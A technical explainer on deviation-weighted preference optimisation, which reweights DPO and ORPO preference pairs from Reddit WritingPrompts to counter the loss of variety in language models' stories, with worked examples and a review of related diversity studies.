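# Deviation-weighted preference optimisation for diverse creative writing

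## Preference tuning and the variety it removes from stories and poems

Deviation-weighted preference optimisation trains language models to give more varied responses to the same creative-writing prompt. It changes preference tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. Ordinary preference tuning improves a model's stories and poems, at least as readers and automatic judges rate them, but it also tends to make those written from the same prompt resemble each other. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) proposed giving more weight to pairs whose better response is unlike the other responses to the same prompt. They applied this weighting to two existing methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO),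 and called the results diversified DPO and diversified ORPO.

Whether deviation-weighted preference optimisation restores variety depends partly on how much was lost in training and at which stage. The evidence on both questions is recent, and some of it conflicts.

### From pretraining to preference pairs

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the prompt "Write a story about a woman who inherits a house she has never seen", it may produce a story, a list of further prompts, or a forum thread about inheritance tax. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses by raising their likelihood, after which the prompt nearly always yields a story.

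Preference tuning usually comes next. It needs preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred (the winner) and the other as rejected (the loser). For the house prompt, the winner might be a comic story about neighbours who have kept bees in the parlour for thirty years, and the loser a ghost story that stops halfway. The marks can come from paid annotators, votes on a website or another model.

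In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the response, such as the answer to an arithmetic problem, developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Post-training" means all training after pretraining.

### The DPO and ORPO losses

A loss is a number that training makes smaller. The DPO loss rests on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good it is. The Bradley–Terry assumption is that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

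$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ is the loser, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two stories with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-rewarded story has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. This is a strong assumption for fiction, because if half the readers strongly prefer the story about bees and the other half strongly prefer the one about a ghost, the two stories get equal rewards, just as they would if every reader were indifferent.

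Before DPO, the usual procedure was to fit a reward model (a model trained to predict how highly people would rate a response) and then to train the language model to score well on it without drifting too far. That second step looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ in response to $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's own responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, and is zero when the two are identical. Beta ($\beta$) sets the price of moving, so a small $\beta$ lets the model go a long way in pursuit of reward.

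This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Two responses to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss that needs no reward model:

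$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The subscript $\theta$ denotes the weights being trained, and the full loss is the average of this expression over all pairs. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then multiplies the probability of the bee story by $e^2$ and that of the ghost story by $e^{-3}$, with $\beta=0.1$ the bracket becomes $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$ and the loss falls to 0.47.

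Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, did away with the reference model and folded SFT and preference tuning into one stage. Let $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$, which keeps long responses from looking improbable merely because they are long, and let the odds be $P_\theta/(1-P_\theta)$. For one pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

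The term before $\lambda$ is the ordinary SFT loss on the winner. The term after it shrinks as the winner's odds grow relative to the loser's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the SFT term. The loss has no KL term.

Diversified DPO and diversified ORPO keep these formulas but multiply each pair's loss by a deviation weight, which increases with the preferred response's distance from the other responses to the same prompt.

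### Diversity, novelty and quality

Diversity here means how much a model's responses to one prompt differ from each other. To measure it, a researcher samples $n$ responses, turns each into an embedding (a vector that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together) and averages the distance over all pairs:

$$D(x)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of response $i$, and one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings is their cosine distance. Three stories with pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 have a diversity of 0.5. An embedding of content gives semantic diversity; an embedding of writing style gives style diversity.

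Novelty is how much a text differs from a specified body of earlier text. Five near-copies of a story narrated by the parlour bees might be novel compared with every inherited-house story on Reddit but have almost no diversity. Five competent stories on five stock plots would be diverse but not novel compared with published fiction. Quality is how good each response is by itself, which researchers estimate from reader ratings, votes, reward models or a language model acting as judge.

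The three can change independently, which complicates any comparison with a base model. A base model that answers the house prompt with a story, a tax thread and a list of prompts has high diversity under the formula, but not all of that diversity is worth restoring.

### How much variety goes, and when

The best measurements come from models whose developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each training stage, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo 3 family. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from each of 13 seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks. One task used 500 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts and stories from Reddit.

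On those prompts, the base model had a semantic diversity of 0.540. On the path to the Instruct model, which answers directly, diversity fell to 0.276 after SFT, 0.225 after DPO and 0.202 after reinforcement learning. On the path to the Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, it fell to 0.240, 0.205 and 0.199 after the same stages. SFT therefore accounts for 78% of the loss on the Instruct path and 88% on the Think path, and DPO accounts for 15% and 10%.

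The stories improved over the same stages. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, though Karouzos and colleagues treat such judgements of creative work as supplementary evidence. The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct responses a sample holds, fell from 6.9 out of 16 to about 2.6.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models at the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints. They cut human stories off at 40, 60, 80 or 90% of their length, sampled five continuations from each checkpoint, and compared these with what the author had written. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), from writing workshops in which recruited writers answered prompts (230) and from StoryStar, an open self-publishing site (100). Among the five continuations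 of one *New Yorker* opening, the variance in style fell to 0.83 of the base level after SFT and to between 0.37 and 0.43 after DPO and RLVR.

For vectors of unit length, mean pairwise cosine distance and total variance are the same quantity, so the two sets of results can stand side by side, at least roughly:

| Stage | Semantic diversity, Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | Semantic diversity, Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | Style variance (Li and colleagues) |
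|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 51% | 44% | 83% |
| After DPO | 42% | 38% | 37–43% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 37% | 37–43% |

In both studies, the final model keeps about two-fifths of the base model's variety, but the largest drop comes at different stages. This may be partly because the studies measured different things, since content and style need not narrow together. The tasks also differ, and a story that is already 40% written leaves less room to vary the plot than a one-line prompt does. Li and colleagues gave the base model only the raw opening, but told the later checkpoints to keep the same tone, style and voice as well. As they acknowledge, their comparison of the base and SFT models therefore mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of training. The step from SFT to DPO, where style variance halves, does not have this problem.

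DPO reduces variety in both studies, but on this evidence it reduces variety of style more than variety of content. A method that changes only the preference loss starts from an SFT model that may already have lost half its semantic diversity, and the preference loss doesn't require training to restore it. That inference depends heavily on results from one family of models. Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 and found that variety in emotion and in the rhythm of topics changed in the same direction, with less uniform results for style.

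Their other measures describe flattening within a story rather than diversity across responses. They recorded how far each sentence moves in topic from the one before, and how uneven those jumps are. The unevenness (standard deviation over mean) was 0.105 in the human *New Yorker* continuations, 0.096 in the base model's, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO and RLVR, so the tuned models change topic in steadier steps. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 20% of the human text, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% after RLVR. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of the human text, 13% of the base model's and 45% after RLVR. The tuned models also wrote in much the same style whatever they had to continue. A statistic for the difference in style between the three sources reached 0.61 for the human texts but no more than 0.01 for the RLVR continuations.

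The base model is a poor target here as well. The spread of style across its *New Yorker* continuations was six times the human spread, and Li and colleagues describe it as writing in too many directions at once. After DPO the spread was about half the human level. A model with about the variety of human authors would fall between the two, and the SFT checkpoint came closest, at 0.84 of the human level. No readers took part, so it is not known whether people find these stories flat. Li and colleagues list poetry among the forms they did not test, and WritingPrompts consists of story prompts, so the stage-by-stage evidence concerns prose fiction and applying it to poems is an extrapolation.

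### Training data or training method

Karouzos and colleagues compare the Think and Instruct models, which went through the same sequence of methods with different data, to ask whether the methods or the data are responsible for the loss of diversity. Think's SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's were about 2.2 million examples from a wider mix of sources. Averaged over the 15 tasks, SFT removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity on the Think path and 38% on the Instruct path. DPO then removed another 4% and 23% respectively. The two paths ended with similar diversity, at 38% and 34% of the base model's.

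The proposed explanation for the variety lost in SFT is that the student learns the narrow distribution of examples supplied by two related teachers. DPO then has little variety left to remove, because winners and losers are already close together. If this is right, SFT on stories by thousands of different people should reduce variety less than SFT on the output of two models.

The design cannot quite establish the paper's conclusion that data composition determines the collapse. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so Instruct's 38% is what remained of a larger loss after a second round of training had undone some of it. The two datasets also differ in much more than the number of sources, since one contains reasoning traces and the other removes them and adds function calls. The contrast is also modest on creative writing, where the second round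 of SFT raised semantic diversity only from 0.240 to 0.276, recovering 12% of what the first round had removed.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. These kept nearly all their diversity on WritingPrompts (0.523 to 0.546). They wrote no better than the base model, winning about half of the comparisons with it, because their training scored mathematics, code and instruction-following, not story quality. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning on other tasks leaves fiction mostly unchanged, but not that a model can learn to write better stories while keeping its diversity.

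For tasks with checkable answers, the same study could separate the variety lost by dropping wrong answers from the variety lost among right ones. When only correct responses counted, 83% of the drop remained on a test of instruction-following, compared with less than 10% on one programming benchmark. Stories have no correct answers, so nobody can yet say how much of the fall from 0.540 to 0.202 came from losing good stories and how much from losing the tax threads.

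### The KL explanation

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the KL term for the loss of variety in preference tuning. Their argument follows from the exact solution given above. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the bee story and 40% the ghost story, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. Under Bradley–Terry the difference in reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)$. The solution divides that difference by $\beta$ before exponentiating it, so the ratio of the two probabilities in the trained model is

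$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{bees})}{\pi^*(\text{ghost})}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, the model writes about bees 60% of the time. With the same reader preferences and $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the ratio rises to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes the ghost story less than 2% of the time.

It would be easy to conclude that the KL penalty destroys variety and that developers should drop it. But without the penalty the optimum is worse: the model would put all its probability on whatever has the highest reward. The difficulty is that one coefficient does two jobs. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which measures how unlikely the model's responses are under the reference, minus the entropy of $\pi$, which measures how spread out its responses are. A developer who lowers $\beta$ so that the model can depart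 from its SFT habits also lowers the reward for being spread out. Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two parts separate coefficients:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy and $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ the cross-entropy. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the house prompt yields bees 60% of the time again, while the hold of the reference model stays weak. Slocum and colleagues report greater semantic and lexical diversity from models trained this way.

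The argument is mathematically sound and would explain part of the loss of variety at the DPO step in the Olmo results, but not all of it. The formula describes the optimum of the objective, and training on a fixed set of pairs may stop well short of that. The argument doesn't apply to SFT, which removed most of the semantic diversity on WritingPrompts. It also doesn't carry over directly to ORPO, which has no KL term, so a loss of variety under ORPO would need another cause. One candidate is the preference pairs themselves. Li and colleagues cite Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who argue that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, and Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who trace the recurring names, settings and professions in model stories to preference data. If the preferred texts are mostly conventional, a model that learns from them faithfully will be conventional at any $\beta$. Deviation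 weighting addresses this cause and leaves the KL term unchanged.

### When functional diversity does not fall

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, found that diversity did not collapse under preference tuning and sometimes rose, which seems to contradict the findings above. They measured functional diversity, which is whether a user would perceive two responses as meaningfully different for the task. Two pieces of creative writing count as equivalent if they have the same key creative elements, such as tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. A language model judges whether each pair is equivalent. The researchers then link every pair judged equivalent and count the separate groups, so five responses score between 1 and 5.

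The studies disagree partly because they started from different models. Jain and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through SFT and preference tuning. They ran DPO and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO for 1,000 steps, on-policy (on responses that the model sampled as it learned). The Think model in the Olmo study behaved similarly. After SFT had reduced its diversity, DPO removed little more, and it slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks. Further tuning of an already tuned model is weak evidence of how tuning changes a base model, and Jain and colleagues call their DPO and GRPO experiments preliminary.

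They also found that tuned models give few different responses to the same prompt. On 45 creative-writing prompts, with five responses to each at a temperature of 1.0 (the setting that controls randomness in sampling), GPT-4o produced an average of 1.40 functionally different responses per prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 1.47 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 2.22.

The measure itself accounts for more of the gap. Before tuning, the house prompt might yield a ghost story, a comedy, a courtroom drama, a romance and a tale told in letters, with different characters and events. After tuning, it might yield the same five genres, but with a heroine who always has the same name, receives a brass key from a solicitor and ends by forgiving her grandmother. A judge looking for differences in genre and structure would count five different stories both times, even though the mean embedding distance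 may have halved. Because the judgement is yes or no, stories can become much more similar without changing the count, as long as each pair is still judged different. Conversely, a shift in tone from earnest to comic may change the judge's answer while the content embeddings hardly change.

The Olmo results show the same kind of disagreement between measures, even when the models and responses are the same. On WritingPrompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's stories became much more alike in meaning, with semantic diversity falling from 0.540 to 0.199. The stories also became much less alike in wording, as lexical diversity (the share of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length) rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A third measure, of whether responses contradict each other in what they assert, stayed in the range that indicates contradiction.

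The one test available is too small to say with confidence whether embeddings or judges guided by the definitions above are more trustworthy for fiction. Jain and colleagues asked 22 annotators to mark pairs of responses as the same or different. Across all tasks, the judges agreed with people better than embeddings did. But only 15 pairs came from creative writing, and annotators agreed with each other less there than on any other task. Half of the annotators used a general definition, under which two responses differ if a user would probably find them meaningfully different. Embedding distance had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their majority verdict, against 0.74 for GPT-4o, the judge in the tuning experiments. The other half used the specific definition for creative writing, and GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.83 with their verdict, against 0.66 for embedding distance.

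Jain and colleagues also found that asking repeatedly for a new response with different creative elements raised the count for creative writing from 2.22 to 4.16 out of five for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 1.47 to 4.62 for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of that gain comes from the design, since the request listed tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure, and the judge checked for the same list. Even so, the models have kept some variety that ordinary sampling does not show. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot repair the collapse on their own. However, they tested only switching off the model's written reasoning, which raised semantic diversity on WritingPrompts from 0.199 to 0.245, and did not test asking for something different.

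## Preparing the training pairs and computing the deviation weights

Computing a deviation weight involves comparing the winning response with other responses to the same prompt, so each prompt needs more than the two responses in a preference pair. Chung and colleagues therefore took their data from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post prompts, others reply with stories, and readers vote the stories up or down.

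### From Reddit threads to preference pairs

Their copy of the forum came from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The *Dataset Card for "WritingPrompts_preferences"* lists 265,174 posts, each with the texts, vote scores and posting times of its comments. Chung and colleagues dropped anything longer than 2,048 tokens, along with comments containing any of three phrases typical of forum notices (a welcome message, the heading of an off-topic thread, and the statement that a submission has been removed). Filtering and pairing together left about half of the responses:

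| Responses | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 845,816 | 93,142 |
| After filtering | 607,218 | 66,640 |
| After pairing | 421,330 | 45,868 |

Removal notices are common enough to matter. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports 1,957 in a corpus of about 100,000 texts from the same forum, all among the low-scoring "stories". Removing near-duplicates from an earlier version of that corpus reduced it from 87,000 texts to 50,000. The data-processing appendix of Chung and colleagues lists no search for near-duplicates and no minimum length, so a one-line joke with 40 votes would stay in the dataset.

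Chung and colleagues use the vote score as a proxy for quality. They acknowledge that it is noisy, because a decent story that few people notice can get the same score as a poor one. Scores range from 1 to 23,079, with a mean of 26 and a median of 2, and three-quarters are 6 or lower.

Chung and colleagues turned scores into preference pairs by first drawing pairs of responses whose scores differed by at least five votes. When those ran out, they drew pairs with smaller gaps from the remaining responses, and they discarded the rest once only ties were left. They tried to use each response only once, because models in a pilot study did worse when responses appeared several times.

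Suppose six people answer the prompt about the inherited house, and their stories score 40, 9, 3, 2, 1 and 1. One draw might match 40 with 3 and 9 with 2, then discard the two stories that scored 1. Another might match 40 with 9, 3 with 1, and 2 with 1. That draw keeps all six stories, but it makes the second most popular one a loser, and two of its three labels depend on a gap of one or two votes. Chung and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs have gaps this small, but many probably do. Half of all paired responses are winners, yet only about a quarter of responses reach a score of 6, the minimum for a clear win.

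In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built stricter pairs from the same Hugging Face data. They kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and at least 50 words, and required a vote gap of at least 25%. They also required the story with more votes to have been posted later, so that a longer time on display could not explain its lead. Winners were still longer than losers in 65% of pairs, so the team removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result. This left 43,827 pairs, about a fifth of the 210,665 that Chung and colleagues trained on.

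To test the effect of the rules, they trained small reward models on looser versions of the data. Without the posting-time rule, accuracy on their test pairs levelled off at 65%, even with far more training pairs. Without the length rule, it levelled off at 70%, and the model scored the longer story much higher in most cases. The best model trained on the strict pairs reached 78%, but it was also larger. The test pairs had also passed through the same filters as the strict training pairs, which favours models trained on those pairs. Even so, some of the winners in Chung and colleagues' data probably won because they were posted early or were long.

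Votes remain an imprecise measure of quality even when the pairs are cleaner. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, ranked them with a reward model trained on the strict pairs, and showed 46 crowd-workers the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. The workers chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

After pairing, Chung and colleagues' training set had 95,805 prompts and 421,330 responses, which averaged 502 words. Prompts had a mean of 4.40 responses but a median of 2, because a few very popular prompts had many more, up to 500.

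### From distances to weights

The calculation takes one prompt at a time. Let $y_1,\dots,y_N$ be its responses. The deviation of a response is the mean cosine distance $d$ between its embedding and those of all the others:

$$\delta_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

Suppose the house prompt has four responses. A, B and C are ghost stories, and D is the comedy about bees in the parlour. The distances are 0.20 between A and B, 0.30 between A and C, 0.70 between A and D, 0.40 between B and C, 0.75 between B and D, and 0.80 between C and D. The deviation of A is $(0.20+0.30+0.70)/3=0.40$, and the same calculation gives 0.45 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.75 for D.

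Chung and colleagues next stretch the deviations within each prompt so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

$$u_i=\frac{\delta_i-\min_j\delta_j}{\max_j\delta_j-\min_j\delta_j}$$

If all the deviations are equal, this would divide by zero, so every response gets $u_i=0.5$ instead. The last step makes the weights for a prompt add up to its number of responses, so that a prompt's influence on training corresponds to the amount of data it has:

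$$\omega_i=\frac{N\,u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

For the four stories the results are:

| Story | Deviation | Rescaled to 0–1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.75 | 1 | 2.8 |

The stretching gives D a weight of 2.8 and A a weight of 0, even though D's deviation is less than twice A's. It also discards how varied the responses originally were. Four stories with deviations of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.507 are about equally unusual, but they would get exactly the same weights as A, B, C and D. A high weight therefore means only that a story is more unusual than the others in its group.

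When a prompt has few responses, a single duplicate can change the weights substantially, so the data needs to be clean. If someone posts D twice, the distance between the two copies is zero, which lowers D's deviation to 0.56. C's deviation rises to 0.58, because C now has two distant neighbours instead of one. D's weight falls from 2.8 to 1.35, and the ghost story C, at 1.54, becomes the most heavily weighted of the five. A stray comment that isn't a story would probably get the highest weight, because it is likely to be far from everything else.

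Chung and colleagues calculated deviations in two ways. For content they used an embedding model called jina-embeddings-v3. For style they used one called Style-Embedding, which reflects whether the same person is likely to have written two texts. They trained some models with content deviations alone, some with style deviations alone, and some with both. To combine the two, they took the geometric mean of the rescaled values before the last step:

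$$u_i=\sqrt{u_i^{\mathrm{content}}\;u_i^{\mathrm{style}}}$$

A geometric mean is zero whenever either part is zero. If D had the most unusual plot of the four stories but the most ordinary prose, its combined weight would be 0, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 0.5 before the final rescaling. The combined version therefore favours stories that are unusual in both respects. It can also give zero weight to two stories per prompt, while a single signal normally gives zero weight to one.

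### The weighted losses

Diversified DPO multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the weight of its winner, written here as $\omega(y_w)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}}=-\,\omega(y_w)\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Diversified ORPO does the same with the ORPO loss:

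$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DORPO}}=\omega(y_w)\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The weights come from a fixed set of human stories, so a developer can compute them once, before training starts, and store each one with its training pair.

Suppose A beats C in the voting. The weight is 0, so the loss is 0 whatever probabilities the model assigns, and the pair contributes nothing to training. In diversified ORPO the imitation term disappears too, so the model does not learn to write A from this pair. The effect is a little less drastic in diversified DPO, which starts from an SFT model trained without weights.

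The weighting favours unusual winners, but neither formula uses the loser's weight. D beating A and D beating C both get a weight of 2.8, although A is the most typical of the four stories and C is the most unusual of the ghost stories. The loser affects the result only as one of the texts from which the winner's distance is measured. An unusual story therefore gets no protection when it loses. If C beats D, the weight is 0.8, so the model still learns to prefer a ghost story to the comedy, at four-fifths of the ordinary strength.

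The last rescaling step also doesn't keep a prompt's total influence constant, because it makes the weights of all four stories add up to 4, but only the weights of the two winners count. In ordinary DPO, the two pairs count for 2 in total. With the weights, they count for 3.6 if readers prefer C and D, but only 0.4 if readers prefer A and B. A prompt therefore nearly drops out of training when its popular stories are also its typical ones. Over many prompts, the average weight per pair stays close to 1 only if winners are about as unusual as losers.

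### Prompts with two responses

With two responses there is only one distance, and it is the deviation of both. The minimum then equals the maximum, both responses get $u=0.5$, and the last step gives each of them a weight of

$$\frac{2\times 0.5}{0.5+0.5}=1$$

Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so for such a prompt diversified DPO and ORPO are the same as ordinary DPO and ORPO. This is also true if a developer combines content and style.

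This limitation affects at least half of the prompts in the training set, because the median and minimum number of responses per prompt are both two. The published quartiles imply that prompts with two responses supply only 23% to 34% of the pairs, and the remaining pairs come from prompts with four or more responses.

Chung and colleagues do not say whether they computed the weights before or after pairing, so it is unclear whether all those pairs really had a weight of 1. The counts describe the data after pairing, when tied responses had already been removed. If the weights were also computed after pairing, every two-response prompt received the ordinary loss. If they were computed earlier, some of those prompts still had three or more stories when the deviations were calculated. Suppose a prompt has stories A, B and C, without D, and that A and B form a pair while C is left over. Before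 pairing, the deviations of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and their weights are 0, 1 and 2. A pair won by A would therefore have a weight of 0 if the weights were computed before pairing, but 1 if they were computed after.

Their discussion of smaller datasets suggests that they computed deviations later, using only the responses they kept. This would explain why they say a prompt with fewer responses has a higher proportion of zero-weight pairs. The evidence is indirect, so anyone reproducing the method should choose the order deliberately. There is a good case for computing deviations before pairing, because a story discarded for a tied score is still evidence of what people usually write for the prompt, and including it requires only one extra embedding.

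### Choices for a practitioner

What counts as unusual depends on the embedding model. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) object in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* that embedding distance often combines separate creative dimensions into one score. Two stories might be far apart because one is a comedy, is mostly dialogue or is set at sea, and you can't tell which from the distance alone. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos instead use a language model to label each story with one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and one of three tones, and to list its named entities, including the main characters. The model's labels matched human labels 90% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 92% of the time.

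They use these labels as rewards in reinforcement learning, but a developer could also use them to compute a deviation, such as the share of other responses with a different genre. Their reward for names falls as more of the other stories contain the same names, which would detect a heroine's name repeated in every story even if the plots differ. They avoid embedding distance partly because they worry that a model rewarded for it will learn to exploit the measure. That concern is weaker in diversified DPO, where the stories are already written and the model being trained cannot change their distances.

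The weights also depend on which stories are compared. Chung and colleagues compare each human story with other human stories, which doesn't necessarily identify the stories the model would rarely write. If three of the four people who answered the house prompt wrote about bees and the fourth wrote a ghost story, the ghost story would get the highest weight, even if the model already wrote ghost stories nearly every time.

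Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Creative Priming*, although they use "deviation" only for distance from a fixed set of responses that a reference model gave to the same prompt. They point out that a model can spread its responses more widely around the same centre without moving away from what the reference model usually writes. Their method trains a separate model to write short creative guidance, but a developer could use the same kind of distance to weight preference pairs. The developer would sample, say, 16 stories from the SFT model for each prompt and measure each winner's mean distance from them. This would also help with two-response prompts, since the winner and loser would normally lie at different distances from the reference stories. But the developer would have to rescale across prompts, because rescaling within a prompt with two responses would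 always give one a weight of 0 and the other a weight of 2.

Albalak and colleagues also adapted the objective of Chung and colleagues to on-policy training, as a baseline that they call Diversified GRPO. The model samples a group of $G$ responses to a prompt, and each gets the reward

$$r_i=Q_i\cdot\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

where $Q_i$ is a reward model's score squeezed to between 0 and 1. Training then raises the probability of responses whose reward is above the group's average and lowers the rest. There are no winners and losers here, so each response's own distance counts, including that of a poor one. The comparison set is whatever the model currently writes, and it changes during training. This removes the need for prompts that many people have answered, but quality now rests on a reward model instead of on readers' votes.

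If a developer uses only human-written stories, the number of responses per prompt limits how finely the weights can distinguish between them. With four responses and one signal, at least a quarter of the stories have zero weight, and with 20 responses at least one in 20 does. With four responses, each deviation is also averaged over only three other stories, so it depends heavily on who happened to reply. The strict filters of Fein and colleagues remove every story with fewer than 10 votes, so applying them before computing deviations makes these problems worse. It would be better to remove only notices, duplicates and other non-stories first, compute the deviations, and then apply the strict filters to the pairs.

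Setting a minimum weight is a simpler fix. When Chung and colleagues limited prompts to four responses, they tried raising every weight below 0.1 to 0.1, which recovered quality but reduced diversity somewhat. In the four-story example, this minimum brings a pair won by A back into training, though a pair won by D still counts 28 times as much.

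## What the weight changes in the trained model

Story D, the comedy about bees, has a weight of 2.8. Chung and colleagues had only one label per pair of stories, so how much more often the trained model writes stories like D depends largely on when training stops. If many readers had compared every pair, the minimum of the weighted DPO loss would favour D by far more than a factor of 2.8.

### The minimum with many labels per pair

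Suppose many readers compare responses $y_i$ and $y_j$, and a share $p=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ of them prefer $y_i$, as Bradley–Terry assumes. Let $u$ stand for the bracket in the DPO loss, with $y_i$ in the winner's place and $y_j$ in the loser's. Labels in favour of $y_i$ carry the weight $\omega_i$ and labels in favour of $y_j$ carry $\omega_j$, so the average loss on the pair is

$$-\,p\,\omega_i\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\,\omega_j\log\sigma(-u)$$

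Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{u}=p\,\omega_i/\big((1-p)\,\omega_j\big)$. Under Bradley–Terry, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is simply $r_i-r_j$, so the minimum lies at

$$u^*=(r_i+\log\omega_i)-(r_j+\log\omega_j)$$

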